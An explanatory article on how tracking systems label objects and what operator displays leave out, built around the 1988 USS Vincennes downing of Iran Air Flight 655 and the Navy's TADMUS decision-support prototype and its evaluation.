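# Showing how machine classifications of a tracked object change over time and across sensors

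## Tracks, machine labels and what the operator's screen keeps

A machine that tracks a moving object usually classifies it many times. An air-defence system or a self-driving car receives new sensor measurements anywhere from many times a second to once every few seconds, and with each batch its software can assign the object a type, such as drone, bird, missile or pedestrian. The type can change from one moment to the next and differ between sensors, but the person at the screen often sees only the latest result, or a single result that software has computed from many. One claim from air defence is that hiding how an identification was reached makes misjudgment more likely. The example of a small object flying toward a ship introduces most of the terms needed to test this claim.

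### From detections to a track

Suppose a small object approaches a warship, low over the water. The ship's radar first produces a detection, which is a report by one sensor at one moment that something is there. A detection is weak evidence of what the object is. HDIAC (2022), a US defence information centre, defines detection in counter-drone work as a declaration that an unmanned aircraft is in the presence of a sensor, but adds that some systems, at some threshold settings, also report birds and commercial planes.

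Software then links detections into a track, the running record of what the system takes to be one object. *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) uses the word "track" instead of "target" because nobody knows beforehand how many targets there are. The system it describes needs two radar scans to start a track. The first gives a position and the second adds a velocity, which lets the software predict where the next detection should fall. Trackers usually end a track after two consecutive time steps without a new detection. The 2018 system instead computes the probability that the track exists and drops the track when that probability falls below a threshold.

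Association is the step between detection and tracking that determines which detections belong to the same object. *Tracking People in Highly Dynamic Industrial Environments* (2023) explains that this is hard because measurements are noisy, some are false alarms, and those from cameras, radars and sonars don't identify the object they came from. If they did, tracking would only require estimating where each object is.

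Methods for associating detections with tracks differ in whether they choose a single match. *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking via Fusion of mmWave Radar and Camera* (2024) describes the common approach for cameras, which scores every pairing of a new detection with an existing track by motion and appearance, then chooses the best one-to-one matching. *State Estimation* (2026) describes joint probabilistic data association, a method with roots in radar that combines all the plausible measurements. The software takes the measurements that fall within a gate around the track's expected position and updates the track with their sum, each weighted by its probability of belonging to that track. If two echoes at 1,000 and 1,100 metres have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the software updates the track with a measurement of 1,030 metres. It may also use one measurement to update more than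 one track, so when a gull crosses a drone's path, a single echo can shift both tracks.

On a ship with several sensors, a person or a program must also decide whether the radar's track and the camera's track are the same object. *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (2018) discusses this problem as track-to-track association. This step, like the others in tracking, can fail without an alarm. The track then keeps its number and its place on the screen but follows a different object, such as a gull.

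### What it is, and whose it is

An object's label is the type that a machine assigns to it. Its identification is the judgment, made by people, rules or both, that it is friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the US Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 report on forces that attack their own side, draws this distinction. Analysts of reconnaissance photographs assume that a vehicle parked deep inside an enemy country belongs to the enemy, and they want to know what type it is. A soldier in combat may care much more about whose vehicle it is than about whether it is a truck or a tank.

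A correct label therefore doesn't settle whether an object is friendly or hostile. Allies and enemies flew the same equipment in the Persian Gulf War, according to the report's next chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. Davidson and Wetzel (2007), in *Common Navy Warfighting Display Symbology Implementation Guide*, explain that on US warships the standing orders for identification, known as the ID matrix, determine whether an object labeled as a commercial airliner appears as an assumed friend or as an unknown. Rules of engagement add a default for ambiguous objects, either friendly until proven hostile or hostile until proven friendly, depending on which mistake would be worse.

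According to *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, Liebhaber and Smith found in 2000 that naval watchstanders compare each contact with mental templates built from 22 factors. The most important factors included signal emissions, course, speed, altitude, point of origin and the response to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a cooperating aircraft answers with a code. Most of these concern what the object does and where it came from.

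The track symbol shows both the label and the identification. In the Navy guide, the symbol's shape and fill colour give the identification: red for hostile and suspect, blue for friend and assumed friend, yellow for unknown, and green for neutral. The frame around the fill is normally plain black or plain white, but a border of alternating black and white marks the less certain grades, suspect and assumed friend. The icon inside the frame shows the type. By default, the whole symbol fits in a box of 24 by 24 pixels, about a fifth of an inch wide on the displays the guide was written for.

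Commercial software makes the same division. Anduril's *Entities overview*, the documentation for the US defence company's Lattice command software, describes a type field that selects the icon and a separate "disposition" field that sets its frame and colour. "Bird", "UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle) and "missile" are all recognised types, so changing one word changes the whole icon. If Lattice does not recognise the type, it shows a generic icon for the air, sea or land environment, so a misspelled type can look the same as an unknown one.

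### What each sensor measures

Radar transmits pulses and measures their reflections to find an object's range and bearing and, over successive scans, its speed and course. A rotating radar typically reports once per turn, every few seconds. On its own it gives little detail, because a typical pulse lasts about a microsecond and is therefore some 300 metres long, far longer than an aircraft. Some radars can also detect the characteristic way a jet engine's spinning fan blades shift the frequency of the echo, which can distinguish a fighter from a transport. But *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* notes that this technique identifies engines rather than aircraft, and the Boeing 757 airliner and the military C-17 transport use the same engine. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Counter-Drone Systems* (2019) reports that counter-drone radars often rely on algorithms to separate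 drones from birds.

A camera records shape and colour, or heat if it works in the infrared, commonly tens of times a second, so a machine can assign a new label to every frame. It needs a clear line of sight, and a single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. Joint Interagency Task Force 401's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a March 2026 US guide to counter-drone sensors, describes cameras as a way to confirm a drone that radar or a radio receiver has already detected.

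A signals receiver measures the frequency, modulation and timing of radio or radar emissions and compares them with a library of known transmitters. It transmits nothing itself, and it can identify an object very specifically, but only while the object transmits. According to the task force's guide, control of drones over mobile-phone networks and optical fibre is becoming more common. A drone controlled over fibre needs no radio control link, so a receiver that scans for such links may not detect it.

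An aircraft's IFF transponder replies only when an interrogator sends it a coded radio query. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a civilian aircraft may carry no suitable transponder and a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. The 1993 report adds that where one side dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so a failure to reply would hardly justify firing.

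Working sensors can therefore disagree about the object approaching the ship, for ordinary reasons:

- Range: at several kilometres the object may fill only a few of the camera's pixels, and software may label it a bird until it comes closer.
- Angle: a radar fine enough to resolve an aircraft's structure receives one pattern from the side and a quite different one from the front.
- Age of the data: an object moving at 40 metres a second covers 160 metres in the four seconds between two turns of a radar.
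- Silence: the receiver's library may hold a perfect match for a transmitter that is switched off.
- Association: a camera that turns toward an old radar position may find a gull there, and the gull's label then goes to the drone's track.

The US armed services had concluded by 1993 that no single measurement was enough to identify enemies and that they needed a composite picture from many sources. A composite creates a new problem for operators, who have to judge the result without seeing where the sources disagreed.

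### What one symbol can hide

By now the object near the ship is a yellow symbol with a drone icon inside it. That symbol can hide four things.

The operator's screen can hide an object's earlier labels. Suppose a camera's software labels two objects, A and B, once a second for a minute. It labels A "drone" every time, but it labels B "bird" for 59 seconds and "drone" in the sixtieth. If the screen shows the latest label, both objects now have the same icon in the same frame. B may be a bird that the software misread once, or a drone that has only now come close enough to recognise, and an operator who knew the label had changed might wait a few seconds for more camera frames. Merging all sixty labels into one for the whole track would steady B's icon, but the operator would still not see that the labels had disagreed.

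The Navy guide does not fill this gap. Davidson and Wetzel let operators turn on a "track history", which is off by default. They do not define the term or mention past labels, but they define a track partly as a series of successive positions. In Lattice, each object has one general type and, optionally, one more specific type. Anduril mentions no component for earlier types in its overview.

The symbol can also leave out the source of the label. The drone icon looks the same whether the label came from a camera, a match in a signals library or an operator's keyboard. Lattice requires every entry to name the software integration that created it, so the data includes some information about the source, but the rules for drawing the symbol use only type, environment and disposition. The Navy guide offers text tags beside the symbol for track number, IFF codes and altitude, plus two free-text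 lines of twelve characters each. None of these is reserved for the source of the label, and the tags are also off by default.

The health and age of that source are a separate matter, since a label from a known camera is worth less if the camera has fogged over or stopped reporting. Lattice stores the time of the source's last update and deletes an entry when it expires. In the documentation's example of a bird track, expiry comes five minutes after creation. If the source failed straight after such a report, the icon could stay up for five minutes, time enough for an object at 40 metres a second to travel 12 kilometres. The Navy guide marks non-real-time tracks with the letter N, in the corner that the military symbology standard of the day recommended for date and time. The letter warns that the data may lag, without giving the lag. (The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology*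 (2022) has since replaced that edition of the standard.)

Finally, the symbol may not show whether the track is still following the same object. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* gives an example from AWACS, the US airborne radar aircraft. Its crew may watch a plane take off from an enemy airfield, which is about the strongest evidence radar can provide that a plane is hostile. Then the plane flies behind a mountain, or so close to a friendly aircraft that the two echoes merge. When a separate echo appears again, the crew cannot tell from radar whether it is the plane from the airfield. If the software attaches the old track to it anyway, a friendly aircraft may be labeled hostile. Lattice has a separate field for whether an entry has been matched with another or split from it, according to the programming documentation for *lattice-sdk 0.1.2* on Docs.rs, but this helps an operator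 only if the display uses it.

These four points make it possible to compare cases that otherwise have little in common, from the Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The questions in each case are which of the four the system recorded, which reached the person or software that had to act, and whether the missing ones would have changed the decision.

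Display designers have reason to limit what appears on the screen, because every extra mark takes time to read and, as *Avoiding Fratricide* notes, combatants in modern battle often have only seconds to decide. Adding four items to each of a hundred tracks would put four hundred more items on the screen. Much of the Navy guide deals with such crowding. It makes filled symbols the default because operators detect them better in dense displays, lets operators dim the tracks they care less about, and removes the icon from reduced symbols because nobody could read it. People also overlook changes on busy displays, so adding history might hide the one change that matters. The guide therefore keeps track history off until an operator requests it for one track or all of them. This reduces crowding, but operators have no reason to request the history of a symbol they don't doubt.

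## Iran Air Flight 655, 1988: how the USS Vincennes came to identify an airliner as a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at an Airbus A300 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked the airliner accurately, but people rather than a machine classifier decided what it was, and one of them tagged its symbol "F-14". The case therefore can't show how a machine's labels mislead, but it does show how an identification reached the captain without its source and how little his screen helped him check it.

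Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the endorsements of two senior officers. His team had tapes from the ship's computers, which showed the aircraft's range, altitude and speed and the buttons most operators pressed, but not what the captain and his two senior watch officers called up on their own displays. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis on the shootdown, reports that the internal voice circuit was not recorded either. The record of what the crew said to each other therefore comes mostly from memory.

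### The seven minutes

At 06:43 GMT (10:13 a.m. local time), Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The Iranian air force also used the airport and had moved at least one F-14 there on 25 June. Standing orders told US ships to identify every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner's first identification was based only on where it came from.

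Throughout the flight, the airliner's transponder answered IFF queries with the code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. Mode II is a military mode, and US intelligence had linked Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s.

The table sets the ship's data beside what people did or later recalled. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The times of some spoken reports are estimates.

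| Time (GMT) | Range, altitude and speed in the ship's data | On the screens and voice circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator enters the track as "unknown assumed enemy". The identification supervisor reads Mode III code 6675 on his IFF indicator, while the ship's system holds 6760. |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The track number changes from 4474 to 4131. The supervisor checks the airline timetable. |
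| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | The crew radios a first warning, on the military distress frequency. |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The supervisor reports Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14 on the internal circuit. A colleague repeats the query and gets only Mode III. Another operator tags the track "F-14" on the large screens. |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | The captain's air adviser tells the task force commander that the ship will fire on the F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away. An officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge. |
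| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, 360 knots | The captain holds fire. Some operators later recall the first signs of a descent. |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | The tactical information coordinator calls out updates whenever the circuit is free. USS Sides, a frigate nearby, radios the last warning on the civil distress frequency. |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The captain turns the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later and hit at 06:54:43, at 8 miles and 13,500 feet. |

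The tapes show an ordinary departure. An Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, and US forces had observed Iranian F-14s on patrol at 350 to 400 knots, so its speed fitted either aircraft. Altitude was better evidence, because an attacking fighter might be expected to dive, but this aircraft climbed for the whole seven minutes.

Nobody aboard the airliner answered the warnings, and the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, counted the silence against it. The silence was weak evidence, because the task force itself briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. The warnings on the civil frequency described the aircraft by course, speed and position, and Fogarty's team found that such calls did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. Ships in the Gulf had one radio for the civil band, and retuning it from the distress frequency to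 reach air traffic controllers could take more than an hour.

Rogers learned of the incoming aircraft about four minutes before he fired. He let it pass the 20-mile mark because the ship had picked up no radar signals from it, but he needed to decide before it came much closer than 10 miles. By then, according to General George Crist, the regional commander who wrote the first endorsement, the crew had told Rogers that the aircraft was ignoring warnings, did not behave like an airliner, had a military IFF code, and was descending and speeding up as it closed. The reports of the IFF code and the descent were wrong.

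### Altitude needed a second look

Four large screens, each 42 inches square, faced the captain and his senior officers. They showed every track's symbol, position, course and speed, plus a tag of up to 24 characters. They could not show altitude in real time. To see it, an operator had to select ("hook") the track at a console, which brought up a small text readout with its number, identification, course, speed, altitude, range and IFF replies. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists no rate of climb there. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to read the altitude, remember it and compare it with a later reading.

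The officer who kept the log of events did follow the trend. He had no console, but from his table he could see the large screens and the air adviser's readout. He noticed the aircraft rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and made the "possible COMAIR" call. The screens never showed his suggestion as a competing label, so anyone who looked up afterwards saw an F-14 tag and no sign that an officer had disputed it.

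Rogers kept his own screen and his hooked track on the gunboats, and by habit he left the readout to operators he considered better trained to use it. He depended on the air adviser seated to his left, who had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it. Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing, which contradicted the spoken reports. The large screens did not show the altitude trend, but the case is limited as evidence about hidden history because the adviser could have checked the altitude at his own console.

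Flight 655 was flying in a corridor 20 miles wide, but the display in front of the air adviser showed the corridor as a single line. At impact the airliner was 3.35 miles from the centre, well inside the corridor's limits. Rogers believed that airliners tried to stay on the centreline and thought the deviation unusual.

### How a military reply could reach an airliner's track

The F-14 label began with a single Mode II IFF reading. The identification supervisor had a separate indicator that displayed replies from within his "range gate", a chosen band of distance, and these replies did not always belong to a track in the system. The main combat system always tied IFF replies to a track number, and for Flight 655 it recorded only Mode III code 6760. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped for Mode II.

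In Fogarty's explanation, summarised by Dotterway, the supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The hook symbol moved with the aircraft, but the range gate, which the operator had to move by hand, stayed near the airfield. At the speeds on the tapes, the airliner would have travelled six or seven miles in that time. The indicator could then show a reply from a military aircraft on the ground while the supervisor was looking at the airliner's track. The weather made this easier because layers of air near the sea were bending radio waves along the surface, extending the range at which the ship could detect signals. Crist called the explanation plausible but said nobody could verify where the reply came from.

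The identification lost its provenance as it was passed on. The ship had received one reply of uncertain origin, but the supervisor announced "Mode II-1100, breaks as F-14", and once the label was in the system Crist considered it "a positive, authoritative identification". By the time Rogers turned the key, the reply was about four minutes old. Nobody had seen it again, although the tactical information coordinator had repeated the query and got only Mode III.

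Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote the second endorsement, thought Rogers would have fired even if he had known this. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy, and that an attacker could use Mode III, or no IFF at all, as camouflage. His argument applies better to the captain's legal and tactical position than to his crew's perceptions. Crist noted that after the announcement the coordinator and the air adviser were both convinced that they faced an F-14. The coordinator later called out a descent that his own readout contradicted.

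### One number, two aircraft

Rogers offered a different account of the descent. In interviews with Dotterway he traced it to a change in the track's number. Ships in a group share tracks over a data link, Link 11, and each ship draws its numbers from an assigned block so that everyone can refer to the same aircraft. The sequence ran as follows:

1. Vincennes detected Flight 655 and assigned it number 4474.
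2. Sides detected the same aircraft and reported it over the link as 4131. According to Rogers, this number came from outside the block assigned to Sides.
3. The system on Vincennes matched the two reports, kept 4131 as the common number and told the other ships to drop 4474. It did this automatically and, Rogers said, without alerting the operators.
4. The British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link at 06:51 and reported a different aircraft as 4474, a friendly strike plane over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Rogers said that it was an A-6 attack aircraft, that the destroyer USS Spruance had given it the number by coincidence, and that it was descending.
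5. At the 20-mile mark Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. By his account an operator typed the number on a keypad instead of hooking the symbol on the screen, read the A-6's data and answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The ship's tapes support steps one to three and the reappearance of 4474 in step four, but not the numbering rules or the missing alert. The question and answer in step five rest on Rogers's account. The tapes do show, however, that someone at a fire-control console hooked 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. The track was then 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, moving at 448 knots. These figures are close to the ones Rogers remembered, while the recorded speed of Flight 655 never exceeded 385 knots. Two operators recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner, which are also much closer to the speed of 4474.

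A five-second reading cannot establish a descent, however, and the claim that the second 4474 was descending depends on Rogers's testimony. The readout would also have shown a range of 110 miles, while everyone was worried about an aircraft 20 miles away. The tactical information coordinator remembered noticing the change to 4131 while the airliner was still more than 30 miles out, so at least one member of the team knew of it.

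Dotterway tried to test the account with 18 altitude readings that 12 crew members recalled. Up to 06:52, most were within 2,000 feet of the recorded altitude. Eight readings from the last two minutes were 3,200 to 7,000 feet too low. She inferred that the crew had seen two aircraft, one climbing and one descending. To strengthen the pattern, she removed the readings that agreed with the recorded altitudes, along with two that fitted neither group, and found that the rest lay close to a line of falling altitude. This step is circular because she selected the readings that suggested a descent and then used them as evidence of one.

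The timing also weakens Rogers's explanation. The second track numbered 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the five-second reading, before 06:54, so operators who recalled altitudes of 6,000 to 8,000 feet at launch could not have been reading that track then. The reused number may still have caused the first false report, and the later ones may have come from people who heard it.

### Stress, expectation and command

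Fogarty's team attributed the false reports that the aircraft was descending mainly to stress and expectation. The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an F-14 is attacking may reject data that don't fit and perceive data that do. Conditions on the ship were stressful. One of its guns jammed, and the crew turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats. The turn threw books and loose equipment across the combat information centre. The coordinator said he spoke in every gap on the circuit because he feared the officers were forgetting the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

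The investigators also had more ordinary explanations. Listeners may have mistaken ranges for altitudes. At a range of 12 miles, for example, the airliner was at 12,370 feet, so "twelve" alone would have described both. One controller who remembered 7,800 feet may have seen the altitude of the wreckage falling after impact. A weakness of the expectation theory is that it can accommodate almost any error in the expected direction. It accounts for the low altitudes but doesn't explain why two operators remembered speeds so close to that of the second 4474.

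A third explanation concerns command. For the Gulf deployment, Rogers had reorganised his watch so that the air adviser both managed the air picture and spoke to the task force by radio. As a result, the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator, who would normally have judged such a track, worked largely as a console operator. The coordinator on duty that day had qualified only through on-the-job training, and in the last minute or so he pressed "engage" four times while the system was prompting him to select a weapon. Crist concluded that the arrangement had removed a double check on the reports from the consoles. The air adviser did not double-check them himself, and told Crist's investigators, in effect, that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

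The gunboat battle was also partly a matter of choice. Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the battle, which was occupying Rogers's attention when the aircraft appeared. He testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned toward his ship. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for starting the fight and for letting an airliner fly into it, and neither endorser faulted Rogers's decision to fire, given the information he had. Command arrangements explain why nobody caught the false report but not why somebody made it, so this explanation conflicts less with the other two than the arguments over blame might suggest.

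### The view from USS Sides

Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. One of its operators read a Mode III code in the 6700s and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and concluded it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for the regular Iran Air service. He and a shipmate remembered telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. By 06:53 people in the ship's combat information centre were shouting that the aircraft was commercial.

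The captain of Sides concluded only that the aircraft was no threat. He based this on how far from his ship it would pass, what an F-14 could do against ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. He did not need to think it was an airliner to reach this conclusion. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west. His position was easier than Rogers's, because the aircraft was crossing his path and heading for Vincennes.

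The operators on Sides had heard Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14, but some of them concluded from their own IFF data that it was civilian. Vincennes had been given tactical control of Sides only minutes earlier, and Rogers told Dotterway that nobody passed the other ship's assessment to him. His screen combined positions from both ships in a single track but had no way to show that their operators disagreed about what the aircraft was.

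### What the endorsers wanted to change

Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. He nevertheless asked for changes to the displays after he and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on an Aegis mock-up. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, he wanted the Navy to:

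- examine a way to show on the large screens whether a track was ascending or descending;
- separate crucial information from the rest;
- put vital data on the large screens so that the captain and his main assistants need not keep looking from one display to another.

He also wanted a more formal procedure for designating targets. He wanted the air adviser or the anti-air warfare coordinator to confirm important reports, such as one that an aircraft was descending, before they reached a captain close to firing. Crist added a programme to study stress in combat information centres and a correction to the order that made every track from Iran an assumed enemy, neither of which involved the screens.

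A mark showing whether the aircraft was ascending or descending would have directly addressed the false altitude reports. It would not have shown that the F-14 label came from one unrepeated reply, or that track number 4474 now belonged to another aircraft, and Crowe did not mention displaying either fact in his endorsement. The endorsers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given how little time was left and how much else was uncertain. No one can rerun the seven minutes with a better display, so the prototype that the Navy later developed is a more useful test of whether such a display helps than the shootdown is.

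## The US Navy's TADMUS display: showing a track's history and the evidence for each reading

The Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) in response to the Vincennes shootdown and to the opposite mistake aboard USS Stark, whose commander judged an approaching aircraft harmless before it attacked and killed sailors. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) lists two Navy laboratories as partners, one in San Diego and one in Orlando. Researchers in San Diego built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors on the captain's behalf.

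The TADMUS researchers first measured how experienced officers went wrong with existing equipment. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports that six pairs of officers worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes each. The officers made an average of 14 serious errors (ones that could cost lives or cause major political embarrassment) and took only about half the actions that the rules of engagement required. Some of the mistakes resemble those on the Vincennes. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, confused climbing aircraft with descending ones, and kept their first judgment of a track whatever they learned later.

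The designers also drew on a study of 14 real incidents. Officers in the study made about 87 percent of their assessments by matching what they saw to a familiar pattern, and the rest by building a story to explain facts that didn't fit together. The prototype's upper half supports the first method, for quick decisions on whether to shoot, and its lower half holds the evidence for the second, which is slower. Officers tested a first version that stood beside their usual display, and the designers then revised it as DSS-2, which has two touch screens and its own map.

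### The track profile

The track profile plots the selected aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and draws the path it has followed. In DSS-2 the path replays each time an officer selects the track. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of contact 7022, which was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and is now at 10,000. The profile shows the descent as a downward-sloping line, so an officer who is also checking three or four other aircraft does not have to remember the earlier altitude. The plot also marks the distances at which the aircraft could hit the ship and the ship could hit the aircraft. A separate text readout has an arrow for climbing, level or descending, much like the mark Admiral Crowe asked for in 1988.

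The profile helps with only one of the four things a symbol can hide: whether the track still follows the same object. A sudden jump in the line could show that the software had moved the track to another aircraft, but the line might stay smooth if the two aircraft crossed at the same height. On the Vincennes, the profile would have shown the airliner's steady climb. The profile does not show what the system or its operators called the aircraft at each point, who supplied that label, or whether the source was still working.

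### The evidence panel

The evidence panel, which the designers called the "basis for assessment", shows whether the software assesses the selected track as a threat, a non-threat or unknown. It lists the evidence for and against that reading, the assumptions an officer must accept to believe it, and any missing information. The officer can then see how the same data fit a rival reading. Morrison and colleagues explain that calling an aircraft a threat may require assuming that it carries a weapon, and that this assumption could prompt the captain to send a friendly aircraft to look.

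The panel partly shows where a label came from, since an entry such as an IFF reply or a radar emission implies the kind of sensor behind it. The designers describe no entry for when the sensor received the signal, whether the sensor was healthy, or how the signal was assigned to this track. The panel could therefore have listed the military IFF reply on the Vincennes as evidence for "threat" without showing that nobody had seen the reply again. The panel also shows only the current assessment, so an officer could not use it to see what the software had concluded two minutes earlier.

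*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes another part of the first version, a grid of coloured squares that compared eight properties of a track with the normal values for threats and non-threats. When an officer pointed at the square for radio and radar emissions, a line of text named the radar that the ship had picked up, the aircraft that carried it and the missile to expect. Officers liked getting this information without asking the operator of the signals receiver, but they did not much like the grid or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from DSS-2. The revised text readout still included IFF and emissions data, with older or supplementary items in grey.

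### The priority list and the response timeline

The priority list ranks the aircraft and ships that need attention and gives the latest alert for each. In DSS-2 it became a row of buttons along the bottom of the screens. The changing order of the buttons was meant to draw an officer's attention away from a single track. A light on each button turns cyan if an alert has arrived since the officer last looked at that track. Holding down the light opens a list of past alerts with their ages.

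This list comes closest to a classification history, and it resembles the change logs that other researchers later tested. However, its alerts covered preset events and required responses, and the designers do not say whether a new label counted as such an event. The ages shown are those of the alerts, so a recent alert could rest on an old sensor report. The list also would not show that a track had switched to another object.

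The response timeline, called the "response manager", shows each planned action, such as a radio warning, as a bar on a scale of distance, with the earliest and latest points at which the action would be useful. A pointer moves along the scale as the aircraft approaches. The timeline restores none of the four hidden things, because it helps users remember what the ship should do rather than work out what the aircraft is.

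### One contact, two readings

In an invented example of how the evidence panel would work, contact 7022 is flying toward the ship at 14,000 feet. This altitude is weak evidence either way, because Hutchins and colleagues treat aircraft above 20,000 feet as generally harmless and those below 10,000 as more suspicious, with many ordinary flights in between. A minute later the aircraft has dropped to 10,000 feet, and the ship's signals receiver reports a Cyrano IV, a radar associated with the F-1 fighter.

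| Time | Reading | For | Against | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look | Non-threat | Civil IFF reply; flying along an airline route | No answer to warnings; heading for the ship | The pilot cannot hear the warnings |
| First look | Threat | No answer to warnings; heading for the ship | Civil IFF reply; flying along an airline route | It is armed, and the civil reply is a disguise |
| A minute later | Non-threat | Civil IFF reply; flying along an airline route | No answer to warnings; heading for the ship; rapid descent; fighter radar | The pilot cannot hear the warnings, and the radar belongs to another aircraft |
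| A minute later | Threat | No answer to warnings; heading for the ship; rapid descent; fighter radar | Civil IFF reply; flying along an airline route | It is armed, and the civil reply is a disguise |

At first an officer could reasonably favour "non-threat". The radar report then favours "threat", because treating the track as an airliner now requires a second assumption, that the emission came from somewhere else. The officer can check whether the emission and the track lie in the same direction. If they don't, the radar report is no longer evidence against the track being an airliner, and the descent is the only new evidence.

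The software needs a rule to decide when the assessment at the top of the panel should change. In *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), Liebhaber and Feher reported that experienced Navy personnel found the prototype's rule too simple. The rule they proposed instead starts with a rating from 1 to 7 for the presumed type of aircraft and adjusts it for each piece of evidence. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. The new rule's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people.

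A list of contrary evidence may not change an officer's mind. In the same research, Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that people switched to a different type of aircraft when the data conflicted with their first idea. Instead, people fitted the conflicting data into that idea, and in about 36 percent of cases with unexpected data they offered an explanation for the mismatch. An officer who believes that contact 7022 is an airliner could likewise keep that belief by assuming that the radar belongs to another aircraft. Listing that assumption might expose weak reasoning, but it might also give the officer an excuse to keep the first identification. The evaluation of the prototype could not separate these effects because it tested all the parts together.

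### What eight teams did with the prototype

For that evaluation, Morrison and colleagues brought eight teams of experienced Navy officers to the laboratory's simulator of a combat information centre. Each team, centred on a captain and a tactical action officer, played four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual display alone and two with the prototype beside it, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios presented many aircraft in a short time, and a good number of them were ambiguous. The researchers balanced the order of the scenarios and displays, trained the officers on both displays and gave them two practice scenarios.

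Observers checked once a minute and found the officers looking at the prototype 66 percent of the time, most often at the upper half. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5.

At set moments, the researchers also asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, and were significantly more likely to take defensive action against imminent threats in time. They also talked less, and the drop was statistically significant for routine exchanges of sensor data, which the officers could now read for themselves.

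Several things did not improve:

- Late in the scenarios, teams identified about as many critical tracks without the prototype as with it.
- Teams warned aircraft, or illuminated them with fire-control radar, equally often with both displays.
- Questions about where a track was on the map, or how it had responded to warnings, were as common as before. The first version was not linked to the map and did not show those responses.
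- The share of conversation about critical tracks rose slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The designers had expected teams with the prototype to delay more of the provocative actions, such as warnings. Several Navy experts argued afterwards that the number of warnings might be a poor measure because holding back can be the right decision. If so, the result is weak evidence for or against the display.

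The paper's abstract is more favourable than its results. The abstract claims that teams with the prototype needed significantly fewer communications to clarify the tactical situation, but the results section reports no overall difference in clarifying messages. Questions about speed, altitude, emissions and the tactical picture made up a smaller share of those messages, but the paper gives no significance test for this. The abstract also suggests that the display contributed to greater confidence and lower workload, but the paper reports no measurement of either.

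The display's designers ran the test themselves, with only eight teams. For routine data exchanges, the reported statistical test has 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 pairs of observations. Sixteen pairs from eight teams can't all be independent, so the result is probably less certain than it appears.

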